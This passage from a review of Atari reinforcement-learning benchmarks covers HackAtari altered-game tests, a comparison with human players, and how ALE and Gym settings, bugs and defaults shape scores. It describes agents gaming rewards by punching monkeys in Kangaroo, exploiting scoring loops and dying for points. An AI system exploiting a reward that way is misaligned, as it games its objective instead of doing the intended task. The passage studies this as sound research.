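| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

A change can also make points easier or harder to get for everyone, so the researchers subtract the score of random play, R, from each score, M:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

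Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. The PPO agent's advantage over random play fell 85 percent, from 38.6 points to 5.6, while people's advantage rose 55 percent, from 5.4 points to 8.4.

By this measure, people improved in 13 of the 15 games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the six methods, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them. But some agents coped well or did much better. In Star Gunner, for example, IMPALA's score rose from 166,881 to 878,106 when the flying enemies stopped moving. The paper's conclusion that agents consistently rely on shortcuts is therefore too sweeping.

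Small details of a change can greatly affect an agent's score. HackAtari has a second version of Freeway with stopped cars, labelled "edge". PPO scored 39 in this version, compared with 8 in the version in the table, while IMPALA scored 11 instead of 35. Testing only one version would have led to the wrong conclusion about one of the agents.

### What a lower score can mean

A lower score on an altered game could mean that the agent exploited a regularity in the original, that it overfitted to the original's images, or that the new version is harder.

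The Pong result is the best evidence that agents exploit a regularity in the game. The lazy opponent looks the same as before, and the only difference is that its position no longer reveals where the ball is. The decision tree had pointed to this clue before anyone altered the game. Agents don't always depend on it, though. IMPALA lost only three points, and the scores of two PPO agents that saw simplified outlines of the objects fell from 18 and 19 to 12. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) cautions that giving an agent objects instead of pixels doesn't remove the correlation, because the opponent's paddle is still one of the objects.

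Overfitting to images probably explains the lower scores in Boxing, where the player's new colour changes neither the rules nor anyone's position. Scores for all six methods dropped to around zero, while most of the object-based agents scored almost the same as before. In River Raid, a change of colours reduced PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, well below the 1,476 points from random play.

Still, a colour change may not look the same to an agent as to a person. The PPO agents received small greyscale images of the game. A red boxer is obvious in colour, but in greyscale it could be hard to distinguish from the background or the other boxer. This might also help explain why PPO scored 413 in Breakout when all the blocks were red but 4 when the paddle and ball were red.

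Ms. Pac-Man is the clearest case of a change that didn't make the game easier. In the new maze, people lost 37 percent of their advantage over random play. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired or had learned routes that no longer worked. PPO lost 98 percent of its advantage, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain its failure. The Bank Heist variation is also hard to call a simplification, because it replaces two banks with police cars that chase the player.

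Some changes take away the agent's source of points. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points. Agents that had learned to punch monkeys for points scored almost nothing once the monkeys were removed. The test confirms that these agents had not learned to rescue the baby, but it doesn't show that they relied on a misleading visual clue. The same applies to Seaquest without enemies, where people presumably earned their 12,192 points by rescuing divers.

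### Whether the comparison with people is fair

One objection is that nobody trained these agents for the altered games. Reinforcement learning is meant to produce a good policy for the game used in training, and that training didn't reward the agent for learning to play a lazy opponent. By this argument, the lower scores show only that agents don't learn skills that training doesn't reward.

Blüml and colleagues reply that people hadn't practised the altered games either, and most of them did better in those games. This is a good answer to anyone who takes a human-level score as a sign of human-like skill, and it makes it less likely that the changes just made the games harder.

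In the earlier HackAtari study, Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO agents directly on nine altered games. In seven of them, these agents did about as well as or better than ordinary agents did on the standard game. For example, they scored 18.1 against the lazy Pong opponent, and 2,228 in the altered Ms. Pac-Man maze, compared with 2,312 in the standard one. The altered games were therefore learnable, and the problem was that skill in the original didn't transfer.

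The two exceptions were Kangaroo without dangers and Donkey Kong without barrels, where even agents trained on the altered game scored zero. Without monkeys to punch, an agent in Kangaroo may never come across a reward to learn from, so a zero in that game is weak evidence of a shortcut.

The human comparison has several weaknesses:

- People may have known what to expect. The sample instructions for Freeway say that all the cars are stopped, although the consent form speaks of unknown changes.
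- Everyone played the altered game last, after at least 25 minutes with the original. Some of the improvement could come from practice, and no control group played the original twice.
- People could keep learning while they played the altered game, but the agents could not. Letting the agents learn too might not have helped much, since 15 minutes is only 54,000 frames.
- In some games, people had little skill to lose. In Boxing they scored below random play both times, yet the formula counts their gain of about two points as an improvement of 53 percent.

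The comparison is most convincing in games such as Freeway, where people started with a reasonable score and clearly improved. It is much weaker evidence about colour changes, because the participants were poor at both Boxing and Breakout from the start.

### Later tests

Other researchers have since adopted these tests. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested agents on all 25 combinations of five player colours and five block colours in Breakout. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on 13 standard Atari games, with five runs for each method, and then tested them on HackAtari versions.

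As the tests become more common, researchers may design agents around the known variations, which Blüml and colleagues warn would make the benchmark less useful for diagnosis. New variations unseen during development would help. Software such as *JAXtari* (2026), which runs Atari-style games on graphics processors and makes them easy to modify, could reduce the resources needed to produce them.

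## What the benchmark software changed

The people who maintain the shared benchmark software have mostly changed the settings the games run under, while researchers who use HackAtari alter the games themselves.

Machado and colleagues presented sticky actions in 2017 as part of a new version of the ALE, but the option had been added in version 0.5.0, released in June 2015, according to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes*. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* add that it was on by default, with a probability of 25 percent. The developers chose the highest value at which human testers could not notice any lag. Version 0.6.0, released in December 2017, added the alternative game modes and difficulty levels.

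Many researchers did not get these defaults because they loaded the games through Gym, which used OpenAI's own copy of the ALE. According to the 2021 release post *The Arcade Learning Environment: Version 0.7*, that copy had fallen behind the official version. Gym switched to the official one in September 2021.

### The Atari versions v0, v4 and v5

In Gym and its successor Gymnasium, the version in a game's name, such as Breakout-v4, determines several settings at once:

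| Version | Frames per action | Stickiness | Actions on offer | Available by name in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 25% | only those with an effect | no |
| v4 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 0% | only those with an effect | no |
| NoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 0% | only those with an effect | yes |
| v5, at its release in September 2021 | 5 | 25% | all 18 | no |
| v5, since February 2022 | 4 | 25% | only those with an effect | yes |

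The last column reflects a clean-up in spring 2025, when the Farama Foundation cut the number of registered Atari environments from 960 to 210. Researchers can still recreate the old versions by entering the settings themselves.

v0 combines random frame skips with sticky actions, so a new action that lasts only two frames has a 1 in 16 chance of never taking effect. Averaged over the three possible lengths, the chance is about 1 in 37, compared with 1 in 256 in today's v5.

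The v4 games date from May 2017, when Gym contributor shelhamer (2017) moved them to newer ALE code with corrected game files. Even without sticky actions, the random frame skips disrupt a memorised sequence. After 600 actions, or about half a minute of play, the standard deviation of the elapsed time is √(600 × 2/3) = 20 frames, a third of a second.

NoFrameskip-v4, which the Farama Foundation calls the most popular version, has neither form of randomness. Researchers typically add their own code to repeat each action for four frames, but the game remains deterministic unless they also add something like a random wait at the start. Many researchers therefore start from a setting in which a memorised sequence of actions works perfectly.

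Version 0.7.0 of the ALE made the emulator more predictable. Some games generate their own random numbers from the state of the console, which earlier versions had not fully controlled. The maintainers found this hidden randomness to varying degrees in 20 percent of the games and removed it. Any randomness now has to come from settings such as stickiness, which researchers can report and others can copy.

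The maintainers designed v5 to follow Machado and colleagues' recommendations. After five months they changed it from five frames per action to four, and from all 18 actions to the smaller set, to match the papers published since DQN, but they kept the sticky actions. If a paper lists only "v5", its experiments could have used either set-up, depending on when they ran.

The Farama Foundation's tables of defaults leave out the cap on episode length, which varies between packages. In its *Source code for shimmy.atari_env*, a wrapper for the ALE, episodes have no cap unless someone sets one. OpenAI's Gym ended episodes after 400,000 frames by default, while EnvPool, a package for running many games in parallel, ends them after 108,000.

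A GitHub bug report, *Atari environments do not default to 108K frames (27K steps) per episode*, suggests that these differences affect results. The user rajdeepsh tested the learning method PPO on 56 games. In nine of them, OpenAI's implementation got different average scores from two other implementations, over five runs each. rajdeepsh attributed this to OpenAI's code not applying the 108,000-frame cap.

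### What Dopamine changed

In 2018, Castro and colleagues turned sticky actions on by default in Dopamine, Google's training software. The published versions of Dopamine's four agents (DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN) had all trained without sticky actions, although three of them appeared at least two years after the ALE began to offer the option.

When the team changed only stickiness, Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN. The team also compared all four agents under their published settings and under Dopamine's defaults. In Space Invaders, the agents' relative performance was similar under both. In Seaquest, C51 led by a wide margin under the published settings, but IQN led from early in training under Dopamine's defaults.

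This second comparison shows that the choice of defaults can determine which agent looks best. It doesn't isolate the effect of sticky actions on the ranking in Seaquest, because the team also changed the rule for lost lives and how often some agents acted at random.

### Which faults the maintainers fixed

The ALE's maintainers have corrected several errors in the code that reads lives and game over from memory. For most of the faults that researchers found while auditing scores or training agents, the release notes list no fix:

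| Fault | ALE releases up to version 0.12.0 (May 2026) | What researchers did themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in detecting the end of play in Q\*bert and Chopper Command | Fixed in December 2017 and February 2022 | |
| Error in detecting lives in Gravitar | Fixed in November 2019 | |
| Score rollover | No fix listed | Ecoffet and colleagues patched Montezuma's Revenge |
| Games that wait for a button press | Listed in the documentation | Wrappers press the button |
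| Freezes in BattleZone and Yars' Revenge | No fix listed | Toromanoff and colleagues ended episodes after 5 minutes without reward |
| Last-life bug in Montezuma's Revenge | No fix listed | Ecoffet and colleagues ended episodes at the first death |

A fault with no entry may still have been fixed. Some entries are as vague as "Some game fixes", and the Farama Foundation released *ale-py 0.12.1* after the last version in the table. One could test for score rollover directly by taking Asterix past a million points and checking whether the reward drops by nearly a million.

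The Q\*bert fix came two months before Chrabaszcz and colleagues published their exploits, so it wasn't a response to them. The release notes don't describe what was wrong, and the two published accounts of luring an enemy off the pyramid differ on whether the player loses a life by jumping. Anyone who replays the trick should therefore check which version of the ALE the team used.

Some games wait for a button press before they start, and the Farama Foundation advises researchers to press the button right after a reset. The *Atari Wrappers* in Stable-Baselines3, a popular training library, include code that does this, and EnvPool does it by default. Automating the press saves training time but also does part of the task for the agent.

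Version 0.8.0, released in September 2022, added optional settings for clipping rewards and for cutting off an episode at a lost life.

The same release also lets a program distinguish between a game that has ended and one that has run out of time. In the Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes*, the maintainers claim that most implementations of deep reinforcement learning had got this wrong. The value that DQN should learn for its last action depends on which has happened:

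$$\text{game over: } R_{t+1} \qquad\qquad \text{out of time: } R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a \tilde{q}(S_{t+1}, a)$$

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step in an endless loop, with a discount factor of 0.99. Continuing the loop is worth 100 points. If the program treats the time limit as game over, the last step before the limit seems to be worth only 1 point. An agent that isn't given the time remaining then learns from a mix of correct and incorrect values, so it slightly underestimates the loop's value. Fixing this mistake makes the estimate more accurate, but it also raises the value the agent assigns to farming points.

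The 2022 setting treats a lost life like running out of time. A program that handles this correctly still counts the points from the next life, so an agent in Road Runner would still have an incentive to die, which DQN's original method removed.

### Gym Retro and Stable Retro

OpenAI archived Gym Retro on May 29, 2026, the same day the Farama Foundation released version 0.12.0 of the ALE. The code is still available but read-only, so nobody can correct a game's reward there. The Farama Foundation's Stable Retro continues the project.

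It is unclear whether Stable Retro changed the rewards for Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, the two games with known scoring loops. OpenAI announced no change when it described the loops in 2018. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for version 0.9.3, from January 2025, mention changes such as new starting points for an ice hockey game and support for newer versions of Python. Comparing the games' reward files in the two projects would show whether the rewards differ.

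Changing a reward is much easier in these packages than in the ALE, because OpenAI put each game's reward rule in that game's own files. According to the Farama Foundation, a scenario file can give each variable one weight for positive values and another for negative ones.

A researcher could use a variable such as the player's position to add 1 point for each step towards the exit and subtract 1 point for each step back. A loop that returned to its starting position would then earn nothing, as with a potential-based reward. But someone has to choose a suitable variable for each of about 1,000 games, and position won't work in a game where the player has to go back for a key.

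### Why games keep their bugs and scoring rules

The maintainers haven't explained why particular faults remain, but their other decisions suggest two main reasons.

The first is comparability, because new agents' scores on a repaired Q\*bert could not be compared with scores from the old game. The maintainers have repeatedly given priority to old results. In 2015 they restored a default for processing the picture that they had changed only a few months before, and in 2021 they left v0 and v4 unchanged when they introduced v5. They also began to accept only game files that match a published list, because editions of the same cartridge from different regions can look different. A corrected copy of Q\*bert would fail this check.

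The second reason is fidelity to the original games. Machado and colleagues value Atari games as a test partly because independent developers made them, so researchers could not design them to suit their own methods. Researchers who correct the scoring rules have to decide what counts as playing properly. They might, for example, remove the reappearing bonus in Bank Heist because they dislike how an agent uses it. Machado and colleagues also wanted sticky actions to work without changes to the emulator, and they thought changing the games' behavior would be very hard.

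These are good reasons to leave a cartridge's bugs and scoring rules alone, but weaker reasons to leave faults in the wrapper. The false penalty for a rollover in Asterix, for example, comes from the ALE, so removing it would make the benchmark more faithful to the game.

Giving a corrected game a new version number could protect old results. In August 2021, Gym's maintainers corrected the rewards in FrozenLake, a small grid game, and released it as v1. But versions multiply, as with the 960 registered Atari environments.

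Leaving faults in place also has drawbacks, because each team has to discover them or learn about them from other papers and then choose its own workaround. Ecoffet and colleagues' patch and their rule about the first death solved problems only in one game, for one project. A newcomer who installs the ALE and trains a strong agent on Asterix could still mistake a score rollover for a collapse in performance.

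The maintainers have made it easier for researchers to alter games in their own experiments. In version 0.7.0, they added a function for writing to the console's memory, and in the release notes they suggest using it to change how a game behaves. The standard game stays unchanged for comparisons.

### Whether researchers use the recommended settings

Two recent papers discussed earlier, Blüml and colleagues (2025) and *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), used sticky actions. A third, Ecoffet and colleagues (2021), used them for only 11 of its 55 games. None of the four published agents in Dopamine had used them. This is consistent with a gradual shift toward sticky actions, but three papers not chosen at random are too few to establish one.

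Software defaults are another clue, since many users leave them as they are. The defaults are split evenly in this sample of six:

| Software | Default stickiness | All 18 actions by default |
|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium, v5 | 25% | no |
| Gymnasium, NoFrameskip-v4 | 0% | no |
| Dopamine (2018) | 25% | no |
| Shimmy's ALE wrapper | 25% | no |
| EnvPool | 0% | no |
| OpenEnv | 0% | no |

The last row comes from Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*. None of the six follows SABER's rule that the agent should have all 18 actions, so even a researcher who chooses v5 has to change a setting to comply.

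The Farama Foundation strongly encourages researchers to use the default stickiness and report it. But it warns that sticky actions can lower an agent's performance, which gives researchers a reason to avoid them. A team that uses them may report lower scores than older results from deterministic games, even if its agent plays better.
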